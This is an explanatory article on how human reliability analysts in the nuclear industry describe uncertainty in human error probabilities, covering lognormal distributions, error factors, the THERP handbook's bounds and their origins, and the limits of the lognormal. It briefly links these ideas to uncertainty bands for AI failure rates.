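# Lognormal distributions and error factors for human error probabilities, and uncertainty bands for AI failure rates

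## What an error factor says about a human error probability

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a set of methods for identifying the errors people can make in running a technical system, such as a nuclear power plant, and estimating their probability. Its basic quantity is the human error probability (HEP), the probability that a person or crew makes a specified error on one opportunity to make it. Nobody knows an HEP exactly, so analysts give it a probability distribution, usually lognormal, and state the distribution's width as an error factor, most often between 3 and 10. This practice developed in the nuclear industry in the 1970s. People who evaluate AI systems now report a similar quantity, the share of trials in which a system fails, and must also decide how wide an uncertainty band to put around it.

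### Human error probabilities and the models that use them

Many of the HEPs in use come from the handbook that set out THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. The draft of that handbook, *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), defines an error as any human action outside the limits that the system can tolerate. This includes skipping a step or doing it wrongly, out of order or too late. An action counts as an error whether or not the operator is to blame and whether or not it does harm, so spilling coffee is an error even if it lands on the floor instead of the control panel.

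The best evidence for an HEP is the observed number of errors of one type divided by the number of opportunities to make them. Without such a count, the analyst borrows a figure from a similar task or relies on judgment. Swain and Guttmann call all of these values HEPs. HEPs vary widely between tasks. A Hanover College course slide reproduces a few from the 1980 handbook: 0.003 for selecting the wrong control from a group of identical, labelled ones; 0.01 for failing to recognize the incorrect status of an item in front of the operator; and 0.5 for turning a control the wrong way under stress when the design goes against what people expect.

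Newer methods calculate the HEP by breaking an action into parts. In IDHEAS-ECA, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), these parts are detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. The analyst calculates the HEP from the ways each part can fail and the conditions that make failure more likely.

HEPs are inputs to a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that combines the probabilities of equipment failures and human errors to estimate the frequency of accidents. According to NRC training slides, a risk analysis determines what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. HRA does this for human errors. In the fire guidelines that the NRC wrote with the Electric Power Research Institute, the analyst identifies and defines the possible human failures, studies their circumstances, and estimates their probabilities. The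 analyst also considers whether somebody would catch the error in time and whether one error makes the next more likely, and finally deals with the uncertainty.

A made-up example shows why that last step matters. Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling once in ten years, the automatic backup fails one time in a hundred, and the operator who must then start a pump by hand selects the wrong control with probability 0.003. Multiplying the three gives an accident frequency of 3 in a million per year. If the safety limit is 5 in a million, the plant passes. But if the HEP is 0.009, which it might be, the frequency is 9 in a million and the plant fails. A single value gives no way to judge how likely the plant is to exceed the limit. If the HEP instead has a lognormal distribution with median 0.003 and error factor 3, and the other two numbers are treated as known, that chance is about 22%. In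 a real PRA nearly every input has a distribution, so a computer draws one value from each, calculates the accident frequency, and repeats this thousands of times to get a distribution for the result.

Swain and Guttmann thought single HEP values were generally adequate for reliability work, and reserved distributions for certain applications such as WASH-1400, the large reactor safety study of 1975. Single values are reasonable when an engineer is comparing two layouts of the same control panel, because a mistake in a shared HEP affects both layouts. They are much less reasonable for deciding whether a plant meets an absolute limit, as in the example above.

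### How to read "0.003, EF 3"

The 1980 handbook gives a best estimate of the HEP, followed by a lower and an upper value in parentheses. The entry for errors in preparing the tags that mark equipment as out of its normal state is 0.003 (0.001 to 0.01). Swain and Guttmann call the outer values uncertainty bounds and intend them as the 5th and 95th percentiles of the HEP. The shorter notation "0.003, EF 3" gives almost the same information. The median is 0.003, so the HEP is as likely to be above that value as below it. Dividing the median by the error factor of 3 gives the 5th percentile, 0.001, and multiplying gives the 95th, 0.009, which the handbook rounds to 0.01.

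Dividing and multiplying by the same number works because the lognormal distribution is symmetric on a logarithmic scale. A positive quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm has a normal distribution, or bell curve. The HEP is therefore as likely to be more than three times the median as less than a third of it. On the ordinary scale, the curve starts at zero, rises quickly and has a long tail to the right. It excludes negative probabilities, which a normal distribution with the same relative width could easily include.

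Let *s* be the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the HEP. In any normal distribution the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. So the logarithm of the HEP has its 95th percentile at ln(median) + 1.645*s*, and undoing the logarithm gives

EF = 95th percentile / median = exp(1.645 *s*).

Because the lognormal distribution is symmetric on a log scale, the error factor also equals the median divided by the 5th percentile. *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a guide for NASA's risk analysts by Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, gives another equivalent formula, the square root of the ratio of the 95th percentile to the 5th. The smallest possible error factor is 1, which would mean certainty.

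The mean is a different matter. For a lognormal,

mean = median × exp(*s*² / 2),

so the mean is always above the median, and the gap grows quickly with the width. The long right tail is responsible. Two equally likely values of 0.001 and 0.009 lie the same factor away from 0.003, yet their average is 0.005, because the high value adds more than the low one takes away. The table works this out for four error factors. Its last two columns apply them to a median HEP of 0.003.

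| Error factor | *s* | 95th / 5th percentile | Mean / median | 5th to 95th percentile, median 0.003 | Mean, median 0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 4 | 1.09 | 0.0015 to 0.006 | 0.0033 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 9 | 1.25 | 0.001 to 0.009 | 0.0037 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 25 | 1.61 | 0.0006 to 0.015 | 0.0048 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 100 | 2.66 | 0.0003 to 0.03 | 0.0080 |

An error factor of 10 indicates more uncertainty than it may seem to. The top of the band is 100 times the bottom, and the mean is at about the 76th percentile of the distribution.

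The central number in such an entry has to be the median, but people do not always use it that way. Britton and colleagues work through a component with a quoted rate of 50 failures per million hours and an error factor of 3. The band runs from about 17 to 150 if 50 is the median, but from about 13 to 120 if 50 is the mean, because the median is then 40. With an error factor of 9, a mean of 50 gives a median of only about 20. So an analyst who holds the mean fixed and widens the band to be cautious shifts most of the distribution downwards. Britton and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the median.

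Some of the handbook's uncertainty bands are also lopsided, so no single error factor can describe them. For improperly mating a connector, the entry is 0.01 (0.005 to 0.05), where the lower bound is half the best estimate and the upper bound is five times it. A lognormal distribution fitted to the two bounds has an error factor of about 3.2 and a median of about 0.016, which is about 60% above the stated best estimate. The analyst therefore has to give up either the best estimate or one of the bounds.

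### Differences between operators and ignorance about them

So far the band has been a range of values that the HEP might take. The HEP might take more than one value for two different reasons.

Suppose somebody has watched every control-room crew at a plant pick one switch from a row of identical, labelled switches tens of thousands of times. The crews differ in skill, and their error rates have a median of 0.003, with nine out of ten between 0.001 and 0.009. This spread is variability, meaning real differences in error probability between people, crews, plants, tasks or settings. More observation would not shrink it, although better training might.

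Now imagine that all the crews are equally good and that nobody has watched them. The analyst thinks their common error rate is probably around 0.003, but would not be surprised by 0.001 or 0.009. This doubt about the true probability is called state-of-knowledge, or epistemic, uncertainty. Evidence does reduce it, because in 10,000 opportunities a rate of 0.001 produces about 10 errors and a rate of 0.009 produces about 90, which are hard to confuse.

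Both situations produce the entry "0.003, EF 3", but they have different consequences. If 10,000 opportunities are spread across many crews of varying skill, the differences between crews average out, and the plant can expect close to 37 errors, the mean rate times the number of opportunities. If the crews are all alike and the analyst doesn't know their error rate, the total could be near 10 or near 90, because every crew differs from the estimate in the same direction.

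HRA analysts often use one band for both variability and uncertainty. Swain and Guttmann say their bounds reflect variability due to people and conditions, as well as uncertainty in their own assessment. For the variability that comes from people, they hypothesize a lognormal for trained personnel on most plant tasks, with the 95th percentile four times the 5th, which is an error factor of 2. They make the published bands wider to allow for everything else they did not know about the plant and the task.

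If differences between trained operators and all other sources of uncertainty are independent and lognormal, the squares of their *s* values add up. With an error factor of 2 for operators, a total error factor of 3 leaves about 2.3 for everything else, and a total of 10 leaves about 9. Almost all of the width of the wide bands therefore has to come from other differences between tasks and plants or from what the analyst does not know.

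An error factor does not cover every kind of uncertainty about a human error probability. NRC guidance on uncertainty in PRA divides epistemic uncertainty into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. The error factor covers parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the value of a number in the model. It does not obviously cover doubt about whether the model has the right form, and it cannot cover errors that the analyst never thought to list. Swain and Guttmann describe unrequested actions, such as an operator doing something extra that harms the system, as the weak link of the whole HRA method because no analyst can anticipate them all.

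### Coverage

Checking whether error factors such as "EF 3" are justified requires a large collection of HEPs with stated error factors, and good evidence of the true error rate for each. The test is coverage, the share of stated intervals that contain the true value. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile is a 90% interval, so if the error factors are justified, about 90 out of 100 such intervals should contain the true HEP, with roughly five true values falling below their intervals and five above.

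A single miss doesn't show that the intervals are too narrow, since 90% intervals should miss one time in ten. Several misses are stronger evidence, even in a small sample. With 20 independent intervals and true coverage of 90%, five or more misses would happen only about 4% of the time. Intervals can also be too wide. An analyst who gave every HEP an interval from one in a million to one would almost never miss, but the intervals would be useless for a PRA.

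It is fair to hold the handbook's bands to this standard, though its wording is a little inconsistent. Swain and Guttmann say in one chapter that an HEP has only about a 10% chance of lying outside its bounds. In another, they find it difficult to attach an exact probability statement to the bounds, but repeat that they intend the 5th and 95th percentiles. Bounds can miss their intended percentiles. Britton and colleagues warn that experts who try to name the 5th and 95th percentiles tend to give values closer to the 25th and 75th, especially for rare events. They offer no data for this, but if the experts' values were exactly the 25th and 75th percentiles, bands meant to have 90% coverage would have 50%, and an expert's error factor of 3 would have to be raised to about 15 to cover 90%.

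To check coverage, analysts also have to decide what the "true value" is, which they can avoid when they only report a combined band. It could be the error rate of a typical crew or the rate of whichever crew is on shift. In the split above, the error factor is 2.3 for doubt about the typical crew's rate and 2 for the differences between crews. A band with an error factor of 2.3 covers the typical crew's rate 90% of the time, as it should, but it is too narrow for the rate of a crew picked at random, which it covers only about 80% of the time.

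Do the bands that analysts put around human error probabilities pass this test? What kind of band would pass it for an AI system's failure rate, which a tester also calculates by dividing failures by trials?

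## How the error factors were chosen

Swain and Guttmann had very few counts of errors from nuclear plants when they put bounds around their human error probabilities. An earlier study of reactor accidents had described failure rates with lognormal distributions and wide, rounded ranges. Swain and Guttmann added evidence from factories about how much skilled workers differ, but most of the width of their bounds comes from judgment, which they used to allow for everything else they did not know.

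### Rounded ranges in the Reactor Safety Study

The earlier study was WASH-1400, which estimated the risk from a population of 100 reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) describes how the analysts dealt with scarce and often inconsistent data. For each type of component, they collected failure rates from the armed forces, NASA, general industry and nuclear plants. They plotted these values and chose a range that covered about 90% of the points, using their own experience to decide how much weight to give each point. They took the ends of the range as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, which are enough to determine the whole distribution.

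They used distributions instead of single values because they expected failure rates to differ from plant to plant and knew that the data were imprecise. The ranges therefore mixed variability with state-of-knowledge uncertainty from the start.

The sources generally agreed to within one or two orders of magnitude, so the analysts made most ranges that wide. They also rounded the ends of each range to 1 or 3 times a power of ten. With rounded ends, a range of one to two orders of magnitude must span a factor of 10, about 30 or 100, which gives an error factor of about 3.2, 5.6 or 10. Human reliability analysts later settled on 3, 5 and 10, and the rounding may partly explain those values.

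This precision was enough for WASH-1400, whose analysts needed results accurate only to about an order of magnitude. They found that it made little difference whether a range covered 85%, 90% or 95% of the values. They also warned that the data might not be accurate enough for general use in reliability models.

The analysts compared their ranges for equipment failure rates with operating records. They found 303 relevant failures in 1972 reports from 17 nuclear plants, and the resulting rates did not contradict the ranges. They had no comparable data on human errors in nuclear tasks, so they broke each action into parts small enough to match data from elsewhere and used judgment for the rest.

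In one of their worked examples, an operator must open two valves 20 to 30 minutes after the reactor starts losing its cooling water. The switches for these valves are in a row with similar ones. The analysts' basic error rate for this stage of an accident was 0.1. They thought this was too high for picking the wrong pair of switches, so they used 0.01 as the nearest order of magnitude. They then assumed a 75% chance that the wrong pair would be the one next to the right pair, and a 10% chance that the operator would fail to notice the mistake at a later step. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.00075, which they rounded to 0.001.

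The Nuclear Regulatory Commission concedes that this approach is subjective, but accepts it because only the order of magnitude of a human error rate affected the overall results, and because the error bounds partly covered mistakes in the estimate. The bounds also had to cover tiredness, confusion and differences between individuals. A narrow band may not cover all of this, since rounding to the nearest power of ten can move an estimate by a factor of about 3 in either direction. If the unrounded values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the rounding alone requires an error factor of about 2.8.

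The analysts also used the symmetry of the lognormal to estimate how one human error affects the chance of another. Suppose an operator has two test valves to reclose and forgets each with probability 0.01. The probability of forgetting both is 0.0001 if the errors are independent, and 0.01 if forgetting one always means forgetting the other. When the analysts judged the errors to be loosely linked, they used the median of a lognormal between these limits, which is 0.001. Using the midpoint is a convention that helps when nobody has counted the errors.

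### Evidence from factory workers

The 1980 draft of the handbook begins with differences between people. Its main evidence comes from David Wechsler, the psychologist known for his intelligence tests, who also compared how much different people could do. To measure spread in a way that did not depend on the shape of the distribution, Wechsler took a group of people with similar training and no relevant impairment, discarded the highest and lowest 0.1% of scores, and divided the highest remaining score by the lowest.

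The ratio was usually between 3:1 and 5:1 across human abilities, but for production work it was rarely above 3:1 and often closer to 2:1. In a table Wechsler published in 1952, for example, it was about 1.7:1 for workers mounting filaments in light bulbs and about 2.6:1 for experienced hosiery loopers.

These ratios compare output, whereas an HEP is the probability of an error. Wechsler warned that ratios based on errors alone were likely to be misleading. He also thought that unwritten agreements among workers had probably reduced the differences in output, since fast workers often slow down to match the group.

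L. W. Rook, then at Sandia National Laboratories, investigated whether errors followed the same pattern. In an unpublished 1962 study, he analyzed six months of defect records from a large plant that made electronic and electromechanical components. He expected the ratio between workers to be small because managers in industries where defects matter more than output, such as nuclear weapons, remove the workers who cause the most defects and promote those who cause the fewest. When he tabulated several types of defect, the ratio was about 2:1.

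Swain and Guttmann expected the same kind of selection in power plants, where a consistently poor performer is usually retrained, reassigned or dismissed. But selection works only if managers can identify the poor performers. This is easier in a factory, where a worker may repeat the same operation thousands of times a month, than for an operator's rare tasks. In 500 opportunities, an operator with an error probability of 0.004 makes two errors on average and an operator with a probability of 0.002 makes one, so a manager could not reliably tell them apart. Rook's ratio is therefore better evidence for frequent, inspected work than for the rare actions that matter most in a PRA.

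Before the nuclear handbook, Swain and Guttmann used such ratios directly in their work on weapon systems. They assumed a normal distribution and placed the extremes three standard deviations from the mean. If the ratio between the extremes is 3:1, they are half the mean and one and a half times the mean. For an HEP of 0.01, the range would be 0.005 to 0.015, far narrower than the bands they later gave for nuclear plants.

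### The assumed ratio of 4:1

For nuclear plants, Swain and Guttmann replaced the normal distribution with a lognormal. They argued that the error rates of skilled people bunch at the low end, with a few people doing much worse. Laboratory experiments tend to show something closer to a normal curve, but experimenters make their tasks hard to get enough errors to count.

They cited a few data sets in support. A 1967 analysis by Swain had found roughly lognormal distributions for simple tasks, but distributions closer to normal for complicated ones. A British study had timed operators responding to a simulated alarm during normal work at a nuclear plant, and the times were lognormal. Jens Rasmussen and colleagues found similar results in Danish research reactors, but did not publish them.

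The alarm studies are weak evidence about HEPs because they measured response times, not error probabilities. Operators could differ greatly in how fast they respond and still have the same chance of turning the wrong switch. The argument about bunching is better, but it supports any distribution with a long right tail, including the Weibull and the gamma. Swain and Guttmann thought the choice among similar distributions would not usually matter to the results.

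For the distribution's width, they assumed a 4:1 ratio between the 95th and 5th percentiles, which corresponds to *s* = 0.42 and an error factor of 2. They called the distribution's parameters "speculative" and said the curve would be "merely suggestive" until someone collected better data on nuclear personnel.

The 4:1 ratio describes a much wider spread than Wechsler's 3:1 and 5:1, even though 4 lies between 3 and 5. It covers only the middle 90% of the group, while Wechsler's ratios cover nearly everyone, from the 0.1st percentile to the 99.9th. A lognormal distribution with a 4:1 ratio across its middle 90% has *s* = 0.42, and its 99.9th percentile is about 13.5 times its 0.1st. The table converts each ratio to an error factor, assuming a lognormal distribution.

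| Basis | Ratio | Percentiles compared | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook's defect records | 2:1 | 0.1st and 99.9th | 1.2 |
| Wechsler, usual maximum | 3:1 | 0.1st and 99.9th | 1.3 |
| Wechsler, rarely exceeded | 5:1 | 0.1st and 99.9th | 1.5 |
| Draft handbook, trained nuclear personnel | 4:1 | 5th and 95th | 2 |
| Draft handbook, HEPs of 0.001 to 0.01 | 9:1 | 5th and 95th | 3 |
| Draft handbook, HEPs below 0.001 | 100:1 | 5th and 95th | 10 |

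The first three error factors are slightly too low because many of Wechsler's groups had only about 100 workers, and the highest and lowest values in a group that small are less extreme than the 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles. Correcting for this raises the error factor for a 3:1 ratio from 1.3 to about 1.4. The factory data therefore support an error factor well below 2 for differences between people. Swain and Guttmann chose a larger value, which is reasonable for less repetitive work, but they did not derive it from the data.

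### Wider bounds for nuclear plants

The bounds had to cover more than the differences between trained people. Swain and Guttmann pointed out that tasks in a nuclear plant are more varied and less routine than factory work. They also did not know the details of the plant, its administrative practices, or the conditions people would be working in, and their best estimates might be wrong. They therefore extended the bounds to limits they felt confident would include the true HEPs.

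They did not calculate how much each of these unknowns should add to the width of the bands, even though the unknowns account for most of the width in the wider ones.

The draft handbook has a general table for analysts who need to set their own bounds. It gives a divisor for the lower bound and a multiplier for the upper bound, which analysts can choose by the size of the HEP or the type of task. The last column here is the ratio of the two bounds.

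| HEP or task | Lower bound | Upper bound | Upper / lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEP below 0.001 | HEP ÷ 10 | HEP × 10 | 100 |
| HEP from 0.001 to 0.01 | HEP ÷ 3 | HEP × 3 | 9 |
| HEP above 0.01 | HEP ÷ 5 | HEP × 2 to 5 | 10 to 25 |
| Routine step-by-step procedure, HEP above 0.001 | HEP ÷ 3 to 5 | HEP × 3 to 5 | 9 to 25 |
| Routine step-by-step procedure, HEP below 0.001 | HEP ÷ 10 | HEP × 10 | 100 |
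| Step-by-step procedure in non-routine circumstances, with a possible turbine or reactor shutdown | HEP ÷ 5 | HEP × 10 | 50 |
| Operator reacting to changing indications under routine conditions, such as raising power | HEP ÷ 10 | HEP × 10 | 100 |
| Severe stress, such as a large loss-of-coolant accident | 0.03 | 0.75 | 25 |

The table applies to experienced personnel. The bands are widest for small HEPs because rare events are the hardest to estimate. HEPs between 0.001 and 0.01 mostly came from routine tasks governed by rules, which Swain and Guttmann thought they understood best. HEPs above 0.01 were uncommon and came from conditions that encourage error, so Swain and Guttmann advised analysts to set those bounds case by case. They also told users to use better data if they had any, and to widen the bounds where that seemed right.

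The categories produce some odd jumps. An HEP of 0.001 has an upper bound (95th percentile) of 0.003, while an HEP of 0.0009 has an upper bound of 0.009. Lowering the estimate by a tenth therefore triples the upper bound, because of the category boundary rather than any real change in knowledge. The table is a set of rules of thumb, so an analyst whose HEP falls near a boundary has good reason to try both error factors.

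No lower bound may fall below 0.00005. This floor comes from weapons production, where Rook and others had recorded the lowest error rates for very small acts, such as leaving one component off a circuit board. The handbook's tasks involve more than that, so Swain and Guttmann assumed that even the best performers would not have error rates below 0.00005. The floor is one of the few numbers in the scheme based on observed error rates, though they were observed in a factory rather than a control room.

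### Bounds that do not fit a lognormal

Swain and Guttmann assumed a lognormal distribution for people's error rates, but they did not require the final bounds to fit one. For example, their entry for mating a connector is 0.01 (0.005 to 0.05), and no lognormal with a median of 0.01 has both those bounds.

An analyst who needs a lognormal has three ways to deal with this:

- Keep the median of 0.01 and use an error factor of 2. The lower bound is then right, but the 95th percentile is only 0.02, and the chance of an HEP above 0.05 is less than 1 in 10,000.
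- Keep the median and use an error factor of 5. The upper bound is then right, but about 24% of the distribution lies below the stated lower bound of 0.005.
- Keep both bounds. The median is then about 0.016, and the stated best estimate of 0.01 falls at about the 26th percentile.

The second choice keeps the authors' best estimate and their warning about high values, and the third keeps their statement about the 90% range. Neither is clearly what they meant. They deliberately made the bounds lopsided because they thought human variability could put the true HEP much further above the best estimate than below it.

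However, they were inconsistent about whether to leave more room above or below the estimate. They wrote that analysts should often leave more room above for uncommon HEPs greater than 0.01. But the general table divides these HEPs by 5 and may multiply them by as little as 2, which leaves more room below.

The floor also makes some bounds asymmetric, even though the rule for small HEPs appears symmetric. For an HEP of 0.0001, dividing by 10 would give a lower bound of 0.00001, but the floor raises it to 0.00005, which is half the estimate. The upper bound is still 0.001, ten times the estimate.

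High HEPs need different treatment because a probability cannot exceed 1. For one group of tasks, the draft handbook divides an HEP below 0.5 by 5 to get the lower bound and multiplies it by 2 to get the upper bound, so an HEP of 0.1 has bounds of 0.02 and 0.2. Above 0.5, it applies the same factors to the probability of success. An HEP of 0.9 means a success probability of 0.1, which has bounds of 0.02 and 0.2, so the HEP has bounds of 0.8 and 0.98. Because the rule changes at 0.5, the lower bound falls from about 0.1 to 0.02 as the HEP rises from 0.49 to 0.51.

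### Bounds under stress

Most HEPs in the draft assume an optimal level of stress, in which the operator is alert and can work at a comfortable pace. For other conditions, the analyst multiplies the HEP and both bounds by the same number. Swain and Guttmann doubled them for very low stress, where people become bored and inattentive. For moderately high stress, such as a shutdown of the reactor and turbine, they doubled them for step-by-step tasks and multiplied them by 5 for tasks in which the operator reacts to changing indications. They said they could find no objective data from which to derive the factors for moderately high stress.

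An HEP of 0.003 (0.001 to 0.01) becomes 0.006 (0.002 to 0.02) for a step-by-step task under moderately high stress, and 0.015 (0.005 to 0.05) for a dynamic one. Because the HEP and both bounds are multiplied by the same number, the upper bound is still 10 times the lower.

That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft. Swain and Guttmann expected operators to differ more in an emergency than in normal operation, because some would stay calm while others froze or panicked. Under the general table, a dynamic task in routine conditions has an upper bound 100 times its lower bound, so an analyst who follows the stress example gives a harder and less familiar situation a much narrower band than a routine one. The wider band fits Swain and Guttmann's account of emergencies better.

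For extremely high stress, Swain and Guttmann gave separate HEPs instead of multiplying, with bounds of 0.03 and 0.75 in the general table. No nuclear plant had ever had a large loss-of-coolant accident, so they used two military studies. In one, researchers put soldiers in situations they believed were dangerous to themselves or others. In the other, researchers interviewed aircrews who had survived emergencies in B-50 bombers. Swain and Guttmann acknowledged that such events might be only marginally related to work in a control room.

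The interviews also came only from survivors. Crews whose errors led to a fatal crash could not take part, so the sample probably understates how badly people can perform. But soldiers and aircrews faced a more immediate threat to their lives than most control-room operators would. These two differences push the estimate in opposite directions, and the draft doesn't show which is larger.

### The 1983 handbook and later methods

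Swain and Guttmann published the final handbook in 1983, after a long review. Robert Minogue, who directed the NRC's research office, wrote in *Research Information Letter No. 140* (1984) that 29 specialists from several countries had solved practice problems with the draft, 13 European specialists had reviewed it formally, and about 60 others had commented informally. Analysts had also used the draft in at least 20 risk assessments in the United States and eight at foreign plants.

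Such a review can find unclear instructions and implausible values, but it cannot show that 90% of the bands contain the true error rate, because the reviewers had few observed rates beyond those the authors had. Minogue wrote that the HEPs were mainly derived data. Some were extrapolated from weapons work, the space program or oil refining, and others were the authors' best judgment. He recommended the handbook but warned users against unwarranted assumptions about how precisely anyone could estimate an HEP. Its methods and data had yet to be checked against operating experience.

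In *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, a companion guide to the final handbook, Bell and Swain (1983) also explain that the bounds rest on subjective judgment and are not statistical confidence limits. A confidence interval narrows predictably as the number of observations grows, but the handbook's bounds were not calculated from a number of observations. An analyst who collects new data therefore cannot tell from the bounds alone how much weight to give the old estimate.

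Bell and Swain also describe the bounds slightly differently from the draft, as the approximate 5th and 95th percentiles of the HEPs to expect under all possible scenarios for an action. The draft's chapter on uncertainty includes doubt about the estimate itself, and its chapter on stress refers to the middle 90% of individual differences. A band wide enough for one of these purposes could be too narrow for another.

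"All possible scenarios" also needs qualifying, because unless the handbook states otherwise, its HEPs assume normal plant conditions, no protective clothing, an adequate control room, average administrative control, and qualified staff with at least six months in their jobs. The handbook gives separate HEPs for some departures from these conditions. Bell and Swain describe the width of the bounds as an attempt to account for the remaining uncertainty. They admit there are no firm rules for deciding whether a plant is close enough to normal, so two analysts could reasonably start from different HEPs before either looks at the bounds.

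The handbook's influence outlasted the shortage of data that shaped it. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the NRC (Kelly and Boring, 2009), included the THERP tables and exercises in using them, 26 years after the final handbook appeared. Its history of the field also lists ASEP, a shorter procedure from 1987 labeled "Simplified THERP", and HEART, a separate method from 1986. SPAR-H, a later method that the NRC uses to assess risk at operating plants, has a beta distribution instead of a lognormal.

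By the 2000s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was trying to make these methods more consistent. Its Regulatory Guide 1.200 and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' PRA standard set out what an adequate risk assessment should do, but not necessarily how to do it. The NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006) therefore compared ten methods and tools with a more detailed list of good practices. It responded to frequent criticisms that practitioners treated human performance inconsistently and that methods rested on different assumptions, which could change the results. An error factor taken from one method does not cover differences between methods unless the analyst deliberately widens it.

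## What mathematics and sensitivity studies say about the lognormal choice

Swain and Guttmann had little more evidence for the lognormal shape than for the widths of their bands, but they argued that the shape would rarely matter. For small HEPs with narrow bands, they were about right. The lognormal causes problems when the HEP is large, when the band is wide, or when one uncertain probability appears more than once in a calculation.

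### Reasons to believe in the lognormal, and conveniences

The best argument for the lognormal is that influences on performance, such as tiredness, a confusing display or an unfamiliar procedure, may each multiply the chance of an error, as the handbook's stress factors do. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, and by the central limit theorem the sum of many independent quantities is close to normal if none of them dominates. The logarithm of the HEP is then close to normal, so the HEP is close to lognormal. Ten modest influences, each equally likely to multiply or divide the HEP by 1.5, are enough to give an error factor of about 8.

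This argument supports the lognormal only where its conditions hold. Suppose one of the ten influences is whether the crew has understood what is wrong with the plant, and it multiplies or divides the HEP by 10. The distribution then has two humps about a factor of 100 apart, and no lognormal fits it. Multiplying large HEPs can also give values above 1, as when an influence raises an HEP of 0.3 by a factor of five.

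Another argument for the lognormal is that people judge small probabilities in orders of magnitude. *Propagation of Uncertainty in Risk Analysis and Safety Integrity Level Composition* (Braband and Schäbe, 2015) makes this argument for safety integrity levels, the classes engineers use to state how rarely a safety function may fail. Each level spans a factor of ten, so Braband and Schäbe find it natural to assume normally distributed errors on a logarithmic scale. The same probably applies to HRA. An analyst undecided between 0.001 and 0.01 is likely to settle on 0.003 rather than the arithmetic midpoint of 0.0055. This supports using a lognormal for the analyst's uncertainty, but it isn't evidence about how much real crews differ.

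The other two arguments are about convenience. One is that a PRA multiplies many probabilities together, and the product of independent lognormals is also lognormal. For example, the product of two independent inputs, each with an error factor of 10, has an error factor of about 26. Braband and Schäbe chose the lognormal largely because they wanted a family of distributions that keeps its form under multiplication. This simplifies the algebra, but it isn't evidence that operators' error probabilities are lognormal. A PRA also adds up the frequencies of many accident sequences, and a sum of lognormals is not lognormal. A computer that samples from the distributions can handle almost any shape.

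The lognormal is also convenient because the analyst only has to state a median and an error factor. These two numbers determine the whole distribution, including values that nobody has thought about. For example, a median of 0.003 with an error factor of 10 implies one chance in a thousand that the true HEP is above 0.22.

Swain and Guttmann also pointed to lognormal response times, but even exactly lognormal response times don't make the probability of responding too late lognormal across crews. Suppose a crew must act within 10 minutes, and a typical crew's response times are lognormal with a median of 1.9 minutes and *s* = 0.6. Its probability of being late is 0.003. Suppose crews' median times are also lognormal, with the middle 90% between 1.2 and 3.1 minutes. A slow crew at the top of that range is late with probability 0.027, nine times the typical value. A fast crew at the bottom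 is late with probability 0.0002, about a seventeenth of the typical value. If the probability were lognormal across crews, the factors above and below the typical value would be equal.

### Two checks of whether the shape matters

Swain and Guttmann relied mainly on two studies for their view that the shape of the distribution hardly matters. One was a Monte Carlo analysis, the repeated random sampling that a PRA also uses, which W. E. Vesely ran during the preparation of WASH-1400. He tried several kinds of distribution for the human failure estimates, and the predicted unavailability of safety subsystems was about the same with each.

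That result is less informative than it sounds. For independent inputs, the mean of a product equals the product of the means, whatever the shapes of the distributions. If Vesely held each mean fixed and compared the mean unavailabilities, he was bound to find almost no difference. Swain and Guttmann don't say what he held fixed or how wide his distributions were. Their suggested explanation is that a well-designed system gives people so many chances to catch an error that no single HEP has much effect. If so, the result can't be assumed to hold for a system that depends on one operator action. Either way, the check could not show that HEPs are lognormal, because a result that is the same for every shape gives no reason to prefer one.

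In the other study, a 1974 experiment, Mills and Hatfield recorded how long people took to complete several realistic tasks. Weibull distributions fitted the times best, but assuming the wrong shape caused only small errors, and they doubted that a better-fitting distribution was worth the trouble. However, they measured times, not error probabilities. The time people take over a given task usually varies far less than the hundredfold range of an HEP with an error factor of 10, and most single-humped distributions look much alike when they are narrow.

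A calculation by Braband and Schäbe has the same limitation. They multiplied two uncertain quantities with standard deviations of 27% and 30% of their means, first assuming normal distributions and then lognormal ones. The product had a standard deviation of about 41% of its mean both times, because the standard deviation of a product of independent quantities depends only on their means and standard deviations. The plotted curves also look similar, but the two input lognormals have error factors of only about 1.6. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as a lognormal with an error factor of 10 would have 34% of its area below zero.

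Swain and Guttmann limited their claim to normal, lognormal and similar distributions, and accepted that an exponential or extreme-value distribution might give different results. They also recommended a sensitivity analysis, which is useful if the analyst looks at upper percentiles as well as means.

### Probabilities above 1

A lognormal has no upper limit, and a probability does. Kelly, Youngblood and Vedros (2010), in *Minimally Informative Prior Distributions for PSA*, give this as a reason to be careful with the lognormal for failure probabilities. (PSA, probabilistic safety assessment, is another name for PRA.)

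For small HEPs the problem is negligible. With a median of 0.003 and an error factor of 10, only about 0.002% of the distribution lies above 1. The problem becomes serious when the median times the error factor is more than 1, because more than 5% of the distribution then consists of impossible values.

Take a median of 0.3 and an error factor of 10. The 95th percentile is 3, and the share of the distribution above 1 is

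1 − Φ(ln(1/0.3) / 1.40) = 1 − Φ(0.86) ≈ 19%,

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution. The mean is 0.80, so a PRA that uses the mean treats the operator as likely to fail, although the analyst's central estimate was that the operator would succeed seven times in ten.

An analyst can repair this in at least two ways. Replacing every value above 1 with exactly 1 lowers the mean to 0.43 and keeps the median at 0.3, but leaves a 19% chance that the operator is certain to fail. Discarding those values and rescaling the rest of the distribution removes that chance and lowers the mean to 0.29 and the median to 0.21. If the software makes one of these repairs automatically, the analyst needs to know which one.

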